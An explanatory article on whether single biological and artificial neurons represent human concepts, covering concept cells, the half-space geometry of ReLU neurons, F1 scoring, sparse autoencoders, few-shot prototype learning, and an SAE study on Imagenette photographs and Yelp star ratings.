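# When a single neuron can represent a human concept: separate, overlapping and nested concepts

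## What it means for a neuron to represent a concept

An artificial neural network computes many intermediate numbers as it turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output. Researchers call each of these numbers a neuron, after the nerve cells that inspired the design, and call a neuron active when it is above zero. Interpretability is the field that studies what these numbers represent, and much of its early work looked for single neurons that represent human concepts, such as dogs or French. Sometimes one neuron is enough to represent a concept, but often it takes several read together, and sometimes no combination works. The outcome depends largely on whether the concept's examples are separate from all other examples, surrounded by them, mixed in with them, or inside a broader concept.

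### One cell per concept

The question first arose in brain research, as a joke. Around 1969, the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT about an invented neurosurgeon who finds the some 18,000 brain cells that respond to a patient's mother and removes them all. The patient still remembers a red dress that walked around the house but cannot say who wore it. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, recounts how the name came to mean a cell that responds only to one complex, meaningful thing. Later retellings of Lettvin's story, such as the one in Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories*, describe a single mother cell instead of thousands.

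The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same thing in 1967, calling the cells "gnostic" neurons. Most textbook writers preferred the opposite idea, ensemble coding, in which one cell responds to wrinkles, another to white hair and a third to several different old women, and only the pattern across all of them identifies one's grandmother.

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) later recorded from individual cells in eight epilepsy patients, whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. The cells were in the medial temporal lobe, a region that memory depends on, and the patients looked at pictures during the recordings. One patient saw 87 pictures, and a cell in her hippocampus fired at all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston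 alone. It fired at most very weakly at the rest, including those of Aniston with Brad Pitt. In another patient, a cell responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in her Catwoman costume, and the letters of her name. No shared visual feature could plausibly explain this range.

The next day the researchers showed the first patient many more pictures related to Aniston, and the same cell also fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the sitcom *Friends*. Three of the researchers described this in 2013 in Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*. They regarded it as a matter of semantics whether to call the cell a failed Aniston detector or a good detector of the two blond women from *Friends*.

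The researchers had never claimed that only one cell represents each person. Of the 993 units they recorded in 2005 (a unit being one cell, or a few that the electrode could not tell apart), 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different views of the same person, animal, place or object. Eight of those 51 responded to two such things. If only one cell among a billion represented Aniston, an electrode would have almost no chance of landing beside it, so there must be many. Scientific American estimates that at most about a million cells represent each concept and that a typical person has at most 10,000 concepts. At those upper limits, the average cell would represent ten concepts. Quanta Magazine reports a similar calculation with 20,000 concepts and dozens per cell. But the true number of cells per concept could be a hundred times lower, in which case no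 cell would need to represent more than one concept.

Researchers now call these cells concept cells. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, use a working test that requires a cell to respond to exactly one of the pictures shown and also to the written name of what that picture shows. Out of 1,415 units, 339 responded to some picture, and 86 passed the test. The test excludes any unit that responds to two pictures, as 25 did here, so the remaining units look selective partly because of how the test defines a concept cell.

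Researchers still dispute what the cells track. On a rival account, some of them fire for faces that look alike, regardless of whose faces they are. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, object that the study behind this account showed each picture only once and used a low threshold for counting a response. They point to a cell that fired for Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who look little alike, but not for Sylvester Stallone, though all three acted in *Rocky* films. Quian Quiroga is defending his own discovery. Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, has come to doubt this whole line of work, according to Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*.

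### What a single artificial neuron can pick out

Nobody has to guess how an artificial neuron works, because its arithmetic can be read directly. In an example from Feucht and Bau, a neuron receives the numbers 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which have weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 respectively. The neuron multiplies each number by its weight and adds the products to get 0.666. A rule called ReLU ("rectified linear unit") then leaves a positive result unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

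Most neurons also have a bias, a constant added to the weighted sum before ReLU is applied. A bias of −0.5 lowers this neuron's score to 0.166, so the neuron is still active, but a bias of −0.7 lowers the score to −0.034, so the neuron outputs zero. The bias therefore sets the threshold that the weighted sum must exceed for the neuron to be active.

Two incoming numbers are enough to see the geometry. Take a neuron with weights 1 and 2 and a bias of −4. It is active whenever

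x₁ + 2x₂ − 4 > 0.

On graph paper, the points where the left side equals exactly zero form a straight line through (4, 0) and (0, 2). The point (3, 1) has a score of 1 and lies on the active side; the point (1, 1) has a score of −1 and lies on the other. Changing the weights tilts the line, and changing the bias slides it. No choice of weights and bias will bend it. With three incoming numbers the line becomes a flat plane, and with 768 it becomes a flat boundary that nobody can picture but that obeys the same algebra. Everything on one side of such a boundary is a half-space, and so the activation region of a ReLU neuron, meaning the set of inputs on which it is active, is a half-space. (The exception is a neuron whose weights are all zero, which is active everywhere or nowhere.)

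A half-space extends without limit, so the neuron above is active at (1000, 1000) even if no real input comes near that point. If a neuron is active at two points, it is also active at every point on the straight line between them, because the score changes evenly along that line and cannot fall below zero between two positive values.

The boundary is flat in the space of the neuron's inputs. For a neuron deep in an image model, those inputs are the outputs of earlier layers, and the matching set of photographs can have a very irregular shape in pixel space.

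### Concepts as sets

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from one group at the University of Washington, defines a human concept as the set of inputs to which a label applies, so that it can be compared with the neuron's set of inputs. Within a given collection of photographs, "dog" is the set of photographs of dogs. Philosophers call this set the concept's extension, and class nominalism is the view that a concept is its extension. On the rival Platonic view, a concept is an abstract entity that exists apart from its instances. Two labels that apply to exactly the same things can therefore name different concepts on the Platonic view, whereas on the set view they name the same concept.

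The set view matches what interpretability researchers do in practice. A neuron's weights don't come with a name, so researchers find one by collecting the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and looking for what those inputs share. Feucht and Bau describe a more careful version for image models, which compares two sets by measuring how far the parts of each image where a neuron is most active overlap with the parts that a separate model labels as heads, or planes. Even the method that seems furthest from the set view, computing an artificial image that activates the neuron as strongly as possible, produces one more instance for a person to look at and name.

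The set view has drawbacks, and the brain recordings show some of them. The concept depends on which pictures are in the collection. If a patient sees no other member of the cast, "Jennifer Aniston" and "women from *Friends*" pick out the same pictures, so responses to those pictures can't show which of the two a neuron represents. The concept also depends on who labels the pictures. One patient mistook photographs of the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, so Quian Quiroga and colleagues counted both buildings as one landmark. They also left the photographs of Aniston with Pitt out of the Aniston set. Had they included them, the most famous cell in the study would not have responded to every picture in its set.

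Membership in the activation region is also all or nothing, so the region includes every input that pushes the neuron above zero, however slightly. People who name neurons mostly look at the inputs that activate them most strongly. A neuron's top twenty inputs can clearly fit one concept while its weaker ones are a mix of unrelated things.

Two concepts, treated as sets of inputs, can be disjoint, overlapping or nested. Disjoint concepts share no inputs, as with odd and even house numbers. Overlapping concepts share some, as "car" and "red thing" share red cars. When concepts are nested, one set lies wholly inside the other, as "mammal" lies inside "animal". The relation between the sets can differ from what the words suggest. Aniston and Pitt are separate people, but "photographs of Aniston" and "photographs of Pitt" overlap because some photographs show both.

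The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and every straight line segment between any two points in the region. For example, if four inputs that belong to a concept are dots at the corners of a square, their hull is the square with its inside filled in. A cross at the centre, marking an input that does not belong to the concept, is inside the hull even though no dot is near it. Any neuron that is active on all four dots must also be active on the cross, because the score at the centre is the average of the scores at the corners, and four positive numbers have a positive average. If the cross were well outside the square, a straight line could separate it from the dots.

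### Covering a concept, and covering nothing else

"This neuron represents dogs" can mean two things. The weaker claim is that the neuron is active on every dog. Zhang and colleagues call this detection, and they allow misses that have zero probability. Detection is easy to satisfy, since a neuron that is active on every input detects dogs and every other concept. The stronger claim is separation, which means the neuron is active on every example of the concept and on no other example in the data. The Aniston cell looked like a case of separation after the first day, but after the second it was only a case of detection.

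Both definitions extend to a neuron group, a set of neurons that counts as active only when all of them are active. A group separates a concept if every example of the concept activates all the group's neurons and every other example in the data leaves at least one inactive. Separation depends only on the examples in the data. Approximation is stricter because it also requires the activation region to fit the concept in the empty space around those examples.

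Trained neurons rarely manage exact separation, so researchers need a score for partial success, and the usual one is F1. Suppose a concept has 100 examples, and a neuron is active on 200 inputs, 80 of which belong to the concept. Its precision, the share of activating inputs that belong, is 80/200 = 0.40. Its recall, the share of the concept that activates it, is 80/100 = 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

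F1 = 2 × 0.40 × 0.80 / (0.40 + 0.80) ≈ 0.53.

The ordinary average would be 0.60. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower of the two numbers, which prevents indiscriminate neurons from scoring well. If the whole collection holds 1,000 inputs, a neuron that is active on all of them has perfect recall but a precision of 0.10. Its ordinary average would be 0.55, but its F1 is 0.18.

Suppose a second neuron is active on 75 of the 80 correct inputs but only 15 of the 120 wrong ones. Both neurons are then active together on 90 inputs. Counting only those inputs raises precision from 0.40 to 0.83 and lowers recall from 0.80 to 0.75, for an F1 of 0.79. Adding a neuron this way can never raise recall, because each one is another condition an input must meet. A group therefore has a higher F1 than its best single neuron only when the gain in precision outweighs the loss in recall. F1 would be the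 same whether the 15 remaining wrong inputs all belonged to one neighbouring concept or to many different ones.

### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons in a trained network are polysemantic, meaning that they are active on several concepts that people regard as unrelated. The common explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. Researchers try to undo superposition by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network, on the original network's activations. The SAE is trained to rewrite each list of activations as a few active neurons out of a great many.

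Call the list of activations x, with n numbers in it. The SAE has d neurons, where d is usually larger than n. The encoder computes a score for each neuron, and an activation rule, Act, turns the scores z into activations a:

z = W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc

a = Act(z)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the original list from the activations alone:

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The W terms are tables of weights, the b terms are biases, and b_pre centres the data. Each row of W_enc holds the weights of one SAE neuron, so the neuron's score is a weighted sum plus a bias, as before. Each neuron also has a fixed direction in the decoder. The decoder scales each active neuron's direction by the neuron's activation, then adds these scaled directions and the constant b_dec to get x̂.

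In a ReLU SAE the activation rule is the familiar one, applied to each neuron separately. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁,

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on the total amount of activation. Without the penalty an SAE with plenty of spare neurons could just copy x through and teach nobody anything. A larger λ buys fewer active neurons at the price of a worse reconstruction. A Top-K SAE drops the penalty and imposes the limit directly: it keeps the k highest scores, applies ReLU to those, and sets all the others to zero.

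Suppose five neurons have scores of 3.1, 0.4, −2.0, 1.7 and 0.9 on some input. Under ReLU, four of them are active. Under Top-K with k = 2, only those with scores of 3.1 and 1.7 are active. The neuron at 0.9 is inactive here, but with the same score it would be active on an input where the other neurons scored lower. A ReLU SAE neuron is therefore active on a half-space in the space of x, while a Top-K neuron is active on some part of its half-space that depends on all the other neurons.

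L0 is the average number of SAE neurons active on one input. In a Top-K SAE it is at most k, and in a ReLU SAE it depends on training and the choice of λ. When L0 is low, few neurons are available to describe an input, which limits how many can be active together in a neuron group. Neither training objective uses human labels. The SAE is trained to reconstruct x from few active neurons, so researchers have to check afterwards whether any of those neurons represents "dog".

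## A new neuron that learns an image class from a few examples

When no neuron in a network represents a concept, researchers can add one and train it to do so. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, tried this with image classes that were missing from a network's training, such as the coati and the numbat, two long-nosed mammals. They left the network unchanged and connected a new neuron to the outputs of its neurons. They then trained the new neuron to tell the two animals apart, using as few as one or five photographs of each.

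It learns by a rule called prototype learning. For each class, the rule averages the lists of activations that the training photographs produce, and this average is the class's prototype. If A is the coati prototype and B the numbat prototype, the new neuron has

weights w = A − B and bias −w·(A + B)/2.

The neuron is then active on exactly those images whose activations are closer to A than to B. The boundary halfway between two points is flat, so a single neuron can apply this rule.

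A neuron trained like this can separate two classes that no existing neuron separates. Suppose two existing neurons output (3, 2) and (6, 5) on two coatis, and (2, 3) and (5, 6) on two numbats. Both neurons are active on all four photographs. Raising either neuron's threshold would not separate the animals, because its outputs alternate between the species as they increase. The first neuron, for example, outputs 2 for a numbat, 3 for a coati, 5 for a numbat and 6 for a coati. The coati and numbat prototypes are (4.5, 3.5) and (3.5, 4.5), so the new neuron has weights of 1 and −1 and a bias of zero. It is active whenever the first output is larger than the second, which is true of both coatis and neither numbat.

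### Why many inputs help

In the main experiment the new neuron had 2,048 inputs instead of two. Each input brings another weight, and so another way to tilt the boundary. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, worked out how much this helps. Take p points and give each one of two labels at random. If the points are in general position, meaning that they have no accidental alignments such as three on one line in a plane, a neuron with n inputs and a bias can split

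2 × [C(p−1, 0) + C(p−1, 1) + … + C(p−1, n)]

of the 2ᵖ possible labellings, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

With two inputs, the neuron can produce all 8 labellings of three points, 14 of the 16 labellings of four, 22 of 32 for five and 32 of 64 for six. If the four points are the corners of a square, it fails on the two labellings that put opposite corners in the same class, because the convex hulls of the two classes are then the square's diagonals, which cross.

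Orhan (2014) derives the count in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* by adding one point at a time. If some boundary that produces an existing split can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so one split becomes two. Otherwise, the new point can fall on only one side, and the split remains one. A boundary forced through a given point has one fewer adjustable number, so the number of splits that double equals the count for a neuron with one fewer input. In the plane, three points have 8 splits, 6 of which double when a fourth point is added, giving 8 + 6 = 14.

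The sum equals half of all labellings at p = 2(n + 1), which is six points for two inputs and 1,538 points for 768 inputs. With many inputs, the share of labellings that one neuron can split falls sharply around that number. At 768 inputs, one neuron can split almost every labelling of 1,384 points (10% fewer), but only about one in 10,000 labellings of 1,692 points (10% more).

In n dimensions, a neuron can separate up to n + 1 points into two classes, however they are labelled. Some neuron will therefore separate ten photographs in a space of 2,048 dimensions even if the labels are random. Success on these training photographs doesn't show whether the network's activations distinguish coatis from numbats, which only new photographs can test.

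### From points to clouds

Cover's points are unrelated and each gets its own random label, whereas photographs of coatis all share one label. Their activations are also correlated, because a small change in angle or lighting changes the activations only slightly. The number of possible coati photographs is also unlimited, so counting points doesn't help.

Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, count clouds instead. A cloud is the set of all activations that images of one object can produce, and every point in it must get the same label. Two extreme cases limit how many randomly labelled clouds one neuron can split. If each cloud shrinks to a point, Cover's limit of two per input returns. (Chung and colleagues use boundaries through the origin, so there is no bias to add.) At the other extreme, each cloud fills an endless flat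 space of D dimensions. The neuron can give all of such a cloud one label only if its score stays constant in all D directions. For c clouds this takes up cD of the n available directions, and the remaining n − cD must split c points. The limit is then c = 2(n − cD), or

c/n = 2/(1 + 2D).

With 768 inputs and clouds of ten dimensions, the limit falls from 1,536 clouds to 73.

Real clouds lie somewhere between, and where they lie depends on their radius and dimension. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, give a short approximation for clouds with many dimensions:

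clouds per input ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D,

where R is the cloud's radius relative to the distance between centres. It works best when R√D is well above 1. At R = 1 and D = 50, a neuron with 768 inputs can split about 31 clouds. Halving the radius raises that to about 77. Both R and D describe only the points of each cloud that hold the best boundary in place, so they can differ from the cloud's ordinary width and dimension.

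The theory assumes that the clouds' positions are unrelated. Li and colleagues note that the centres of real object clouds are substantially correlated, particularly in early layers, so they remove the correlated directions before applying the theory.

### Predicting the errors

Capacity concerns whether a suitable neuron exists, given complete knowledge of the clouds. A neuron that has seen five coatis has only a rough idea of where the coati cloud is. To predict how often it will be wrong, Sorscher and colleagues treat each cloud as an ellipsoid and describe it with a few numbers. Its centre is the average of all its examples. Its radius R is roughly the distance from the centre to a typical example. Its effective dimension D depends on how evenly the cloud spreads along its axes. If the radii along the separate axes are R₁, R₂ and so on, then

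D = (R₁² + R₂² + …)² / (R₁⁴ + R₂⁴ + …).

A cloud with equal radii along 50 axes has an effective dimension of 50. In one example from Chung and colleagues, a cloud has 200 axes, but 190 of them are a tenth as long as the other ten, so its effective dimension is about 14.

Take a new photograph from class a, which the neuron has to distinguish from class b after m training examples of each. The predicted error is H(SNR), where H(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies above x. A signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 means 50% errors, a ratio of 1 means 16%, and a ratio of 2 means 2.3%. With short names for its terms, the formula is

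SNR = ½ × [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √[1/(m·D_a) + O_b/m + O_a].

S is the squared distance between the two centres, divided by R_a². The farther apart the centres are, the fewer the errors.

The next term compares the radii. A prototype made from m examples misses the true centre by a squared distance of about R²/m, so the prototype of the wider class is less accurate. If class a is wider, its new photographs tend to be too far from their own prototype, and the neuron assigns too many of them to class b. For example, when the neuron learned to tell prairie gentians from plumbagos using one example of each, it recognised 87% of the gentians but only 44% of the plumbagos, which is worse than chance. The term shrinks as more training examples make both prototypes more accurate.

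Dimension appears under the square root, where it reduces the noise. In a cloud with few dimensions, the distance from a new photograph to a training photograph varies a lot by chance. With many dimensions, the differences average out and the distances are nearly equal. Extra training examples have the same effect, so m and D_a appear in the formula only as a product.

O_a and O_b measure how far each cloud spreads along the line between the two centres. If the coati cloud is long in that direction, some coatis lie on the numbat side of the boundary. O_b shrinks as m grows because it comes from the training examples, but O_a comes from the new photographs and does not shrink. Prototype learning can't correct for this because it uses only the averages. A neuron that also took the shape of the clouds into account could tilt its boundary and do better.

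To see the sizes involved, start with the standard artificial clouds of Sorscher and colleagues. Both have a radius of 2 and a dimension of 50, their centres are 1 apart, and there is no overlap. S is then 1/4. With one training example,

SNR = ½ × 0.25 / √(1/50) ≈ 0.88,

which means an error of 19%. Five examples raise the ratio to 1.98 and lower the error to 2.4%. The table changes one thing at a time.

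| Clouds | Error on class a, one example | Error on class a, five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 19% | 2.4% |
| Centres 2 apart | 0.02% | practically zero |
| Class b has a radius of 1.8 | 42% | 4.7% |
| Dimension of 10 | 35% | 19% |
| O_a and O_b both 0.01 | 27% | 16% |

In the last row, no number of training examples brings the error below 11%. In the first row, the neuron does well even though the centres are closer together than either cloud's radius. This is possible because in 50 dimensions almost all of each cloud's spread is in directions that do not matter for the boundary. Two balls that overlapped this much in two dimensions would be impossible to separate well.

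The formula keeps only the largest terms. *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, a student course paper by Kishida, gives the smaller terms it leaves out. Including them raises the calculated five-example error in the starting case from 2.4% to about 3.3%.

### How the neuron did on photographs and brain recordings

The main network was ResNet50, which had learned 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Sorscher and colleagues chose another 1,000 ImageNet classes and took 500 photographs of each. They used only the most specific classes, such as "wildebeest", not broad ones such as "mammal", so the experiment included no nested concepts. For every pair of new classes, they built a neuron from a few photographs and tested it on others.

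The neurons classified an average of 98.6% of new photographs correctly after training on five photographs per class, and 92.0% after training on one, where chance is 50%. With five per class, the same kind of neuron reached 66% on raw pixels and 56% on a ResNet50 with random weights. In all these settings, some neuron could have split the ten training photographs perfectly, so the difference in accuracy comes from how the trained network arranges its activations. Networks trained without class labels also gave good results.

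With only about 200 of its 2,048 inputs from the network, chosen at random, the neuron was almost as accurate. Sorscher and colleagues also built neurons for new classes from the classes' names, without photographs. They first matched the network's prototypes for familiar classes to a language model's representations of those classes' names, using a rotation, a shift and a change of scale. They then converted the names of new classes into prototypes. The resulting neurons were right 93.4% of the time, slightly more often than neurons built from one photograph.

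A more elaborate rule would not have helped much. One alternative stores every training photograph and gives each new photograph the label of the nearest stored one. The number of examples this rule needs to outperform prototype learning grows exponentially with dimension, roughly as exp(D/10) in this network. The classes have an effective dimension of about 35, so the rule would need about 33 photographs per class to do better.

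The monkey experiment used another group's recordings from macaques that were shown 3,200 images of 64 computer-generated objects. The recordings came from 168 sites in the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual system, and 88 in V4, an earlier one. The new neuron was calculated from these recordings, not trained in a monkey's brain. With five examples, it scored 84% using the IT recordings and 69% using those from V4. ResNet50 scored 93% on the same images, so they were harder than the ImageNet photographs. The simulated neuron's input for each image was averaged over about 50 viewings, an advantage a real neuron would lack.

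The formula's predictions closely matched the measured errors for the network and for IT, including which pairs were hard. But its terms were calculated from the complete set of images, 500 per class for the network and 50 per object for the monkeys. The formula therefore explains errors after the fact, and someone with only five images of coatis could not use it to predict how well their neuron will work.

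A neuron trained this way is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a network's labeled activations. Its success shows that the activations contain enough information to tell coatis from numbats, but not that any neuron already in the network or in an SAE represents either animal.

### Tests since 2022

The formula has held up outside the original data, although its terms matter to different degrees in different systems. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) estimated the formula's terms from a large set of human brain scans. Accuracy differed between regions of the visual cortex mainly because the distance between class centres differed. Across most layers of the artificial networks, it differed mainly because effective dimension differed. Sorscher and colleagues had already noticed a similar mismatch between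 monkeys and networks. In monkeys, dimension is lowest in V4, but in the network layer that best matches V4, it is among the highest.

*Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) applies the formula to abstract rules in visual puzzles. Each cloud contains examples of one rule instead of photographs of one object, and the formula again predicts the errors accurately. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* extends the approach to text, mainly using LLaMa-3-8B, and finds patterns across layers that are specific to language models.

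Kishida's simulations suggest that the formula overestimates errors when there are many examples. It predicts that errors level off once overlap is the main source of noise, but the simulated errors kept falling below that level. The simulations used artificial clouds, and the formula went wrong at numbers well beyond a handful of examples.

The two theories also differ on dimension because they measure different things. Fewer dimensions let one neuron split more clouds, since each dimension of a cloud restricts a boundary that must get the whole cloud right. But learning from few examples is easier with more dimensions, which average out some of the luck in a small sample. Trained networks seem to compromise, since Li and colleagues report that effective dimension rises steeply in the early layers and falls again in the last ones.

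### One class against all others

All the accuracies above are for choosing between two classes. A coati-versus-numbat neuron that receives a photograph of a bus will be active or inactive depending on which prototype is nearer. It can therefore distinguish coatis from numbats almost perfectly and still be a poor detector of coatis.

The neuron would have a low F1 as a coati detector across 1,000 classes. Suppose it is active on 98.6% of coatis and on only 1.4% of the photographs in each of the other 999 classes, all of equal size. This assumption is generous, since the neuron learned from only one of those other classes. Its recall is 0.986, but false alarms from the 999 classes reduce its precision to 0.066, so its F1 is about 0.12.

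Prototype learning extends to many classes, and Sorscher and colleagues found that the same geometric quantities determine the errors. However, detecting one class among many takes a group of neurons. An image counts as a coati only if it is closer to the coati prototype than to every other prototype. With 1,000 classes, this requires 999 neurons, each comparing the coati prototype with one other, to be active at once.

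A single neuron may still be able to separate coatis from everything else. Chung and colleagues find that when a small share f of the clouds has the positive label, one neuron can split many more clouds than when the labels are half and half, provided that f times the squared radius is well below 1. For one class in 1,000, that allows clouds several times wider than the distance from their centres to the origin. For much larger clouds, the gain disappears and the limit is about 1/D clouds per input, however rare the positive label is. These limits assume that the neuron has the best possible weights, and five photographs of a coati are unlikely to be enough to find them.

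## Ten photo classes and five star ratings

Someone training a neuron to detect coatis can use labels to set its boundary. An SAE is trained without labels, so none of its neurons has to fit coatis or any other class. Zhang and colleagues measured how well such neurons fit human concepts in real data, using ten classes of photographs and sentences from Yelp, where customers review businesses and give them one to five stars.

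### The photographs and the sentences

The photographs come from Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, including tench (a freshwater fish), English springers (a breed of dog), churches, French horns and chain saws. Its creator, Jeremy Howard, explains in *Imagenette, gentille imagenette* that he mainly wanted a small dataset for quickly checking whether an idea might work. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models, describes the ten classes as easy to classify, so even the hardest class in this test is easy by ImageNet's standards.

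The catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists 9,469 training images and 3,925 validation images, for a total of 13,394, or about 1,340 per class. Zhang and colleagues give around 13,000 per class, which must be a slip because that is about the size of the whole dataset.

An image model called DINOv3 converts each photograph into 201 lists of 768 numbers. There is one list for each of the 196 squares in a 14-by-14 grid, one that summarises the whole image, and four extras that belong to no particular part of it. The SAEs were trained on all 201.

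For the text, Zhang and colleagues split reviews from Yelp's Open Dataset into sentences and gave each sentence the star rating of its review. An OpenAI model, text-embedding-3-small, converted each sentence into 1,536 numbers. But a single sentence may not reflect the rating of its review. In a different collection on Hugging Face, which has 700,000 whole reviews divided equally among the ratings, a furious customer complains that a garage gave him a used tire and asks, "So there are resentful tire slashers?" The whole review deserves a low rating, but that sentence alone could belong to a review with any number of stars. Sentences like this make the ratings overlap, no matter how good the neurons are.

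### Choosing an easy and a hard concept

To find out which concepts were easy, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) for each concept to separate it from all the others. An SVM places a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides, and these SVMs were given a heavy penalty for every training example on the wrong side. If no example ends up on the wrong side, the concept's convex hull does not meet the hull of all the other examples, which is exactly when a single ReLU neuron can separate the concept. The SVM's errors therefore measure how far a concept is from being separable by one neuron.

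Tench had the lowest error of the photo classes, about one in 100,000, and chain saws had the highest. Among the ratings, one star had the lowest error and four stars the highest.

An extreme rating may be easier for a single neuron to represent because it has neighbours on only one side. Suppose the five ratings lay along a straight line, at positions 1 to 5. A ReLU neuron with a weight of −1 and a bias of 1.5 would be active only at 1. No single ReLU neuron could be active only at 4, because 4 lies between 3 and 5. Two neurons could represent it together if one were active above 3.5 and the other below 4.5, since both would be active only at 4. With 1,536 dimensions available, though, the ratings need not lie on a line. If they lay along a suitable curve, a flat boundary could separate any one of them from the rest.

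Mixed feelings are probably a bigger obstacle. A four-star review can combine praise with a complaint, so some of its sentences look like five-star praise and others like two-star complaints. If the same sentence occurs under two ratings, no boundary can separate the two copies. Both explanations also apply to two and three stars, so neither explains why four stars were the hardest.

### Combining the best neurons

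Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs of many widths, with 2 to 128 times as many neurons as the input has numbers. At 16 times the input size, an SAE has 12,288 neurons for the photographs and 24,576 for the sentences. For each concept, they ranked all the neurons by F1 and formed groups from the best one, the best two and so on, up to the best 20. They recorded the group size with the highest F1.

In one ReLU SAE 16 times as wide as its input, the best single neuron for tench had an F1 of 0.446, and the best five together reached 0.768. A neuron that was active on every photograph would score about 0.18 for tench, so 0.446 is only a modest improvement. If the best single neuron is active on every tench, 71% of the photographs that activate it show something else. For one-star sentences, using three neurons raised F1 from 0.541 to 0.590.

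Tench needed five neurons even though the SVM had shown that one flat boundary separates it almost perfectly. No neuron in this SAE has such a boundary, so several poorly placed ones have to be combined. By contrast, a concept in the middle of others would need a group of neurons however well the SAE was trained.

Ranking neurons by their individual scores is a crude way to build a group, because the five best neurons might all exclude the same wrong photographs. But 12,288 neurons can form more than two billion billion groups of five, which is too many to try. Zhang and colleagues did try every group on smaller SAEs trained on artificial clusters, and found that ranking reached nearly the same F1 as the best possible group but used more neurons. On the photographs and sentences, they compared ranking with four other shortcuts, such as adding one neuron at a time. For ReLU SAEs, ranking reached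 similar scores with far fewer neurons. Ranking is therefore a reasonable method, but a group smaller than the five neurons it found for tench might do as well.

### Why larger groups sometimes do worse

As the group grows, F1 can fall from the start, rise to a peak and then fall, or rise slowly. The pattern depends mainly on L0, the average number of neurons active on one input.

When L0 is low, F1 typically falls. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show tench, and two neurons are each active on 40 tench and 5 other photographs. Only 5 tench activate both neurons, and the other photographs are different for each. Each neuron alone has an F1 of 0.55, but together they score 0.10 because they cover mostly different parts of the concept. The score is low partly because a group is defined to require all its neurons to be active. A rule that accepted a photograph if either neuron was active would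 find 75 tench with 10 false positives, for an F1 of 0.81.

When L0 is high, each neuron is active on a large share of all inputs. Suppose every neuron is active on 95 of the 100 tench photographs and on 600 of the 900 others. One such neuron has an F1 of 0.24. If the neurons' mistakes were unrelated, each added neuron would remove a third of the remaining wrong photographs but only 5% of the remaining tench, and ten neurons together would have an F1 of 0.68. But neurons in a dense SAE tend to be active on the same inputs, so each added neuron removes fewer wrong photographs and F1 rises more slowly.

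At intermediate L0, the first few neurons mostly remove photographs of other classes, but later ones mostly remove photographs of tench, so F1 is highest with a small group of neurons.

Among SAEs of the same width, denser ones needed larger groups to reach their best score. The average rank correlation between L0 and the best group size was between 0.76 and 0.82. This is partly arithmetic, because no group of three can be active in a Top-K SAE with k = 2.

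Width had a less consistent effect. Among ReLU SAEs with a similar L0, wider ones tended to need fewer neurons. The correlation between width and the number of neurons needed averaged −0.68 for the photographs and −0.40 for the sentences. The correlations for the sentences varied so much (a standard deviation of 0.70) that wider SAEs must have needed more neurons in some cases. For Top-K SAEs, width explained almost none of the variation in group size or in the improvement from grouping, whereas L0 explained about half to four fifths of it. A wider SAE has more neurons to choose from, but the extra neurons help only if their boundaries are in useful places.

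### One Top-K neuron against several ReLU neurons

Thirteen of the 15 concepts reached their best ReLU score with several neurons. But when Zhang and colleagues compared all the SAEs of both types, 12 of the 15 reached their best score with a single Top-K neuron. This does not conflict with the advantage that groups have over single ReLU neurons, because the activation region of a Top-K neuron need not be a half-space. A Top-K neuron is active only on the part of its half-space where its score is among the k highest.

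In a small example from Zhang and colleagues, three neurons receive one number, x, and have scores of 1, x + 2 and −x + 2, with k = 2.

| x | Score of neuron 1 | Score of neuron 2 | Score of neuron 3 | Active neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 and 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 and 2 |

Neuron 1 is active at −2 and 2 but not at 0, which is impossible for a ReLU neuron because 0 lies between the other two points. Neuron 2 outscores neuron 1 above −1, and neuron 3 outscores it below 1. Between −1 and 1 both outscore it, so it is inactive. Neuron 1 has the same score everywhere, so the edges of this gap depend entirely on the other two neurons.

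Competition between neurons can also limit a neuron's activity to an enclosed region. If three neurons had scores of 1, x and −x, and k were 1, the first would be active only when x was between −1 and 1. It could then separate a concept that has other examples on both sides, such as four stars, between three and five, if the ratings lay on a line. In an SAE with 12,288 neurons, any of the other 12,287 might add a boundary to a neuron's region.

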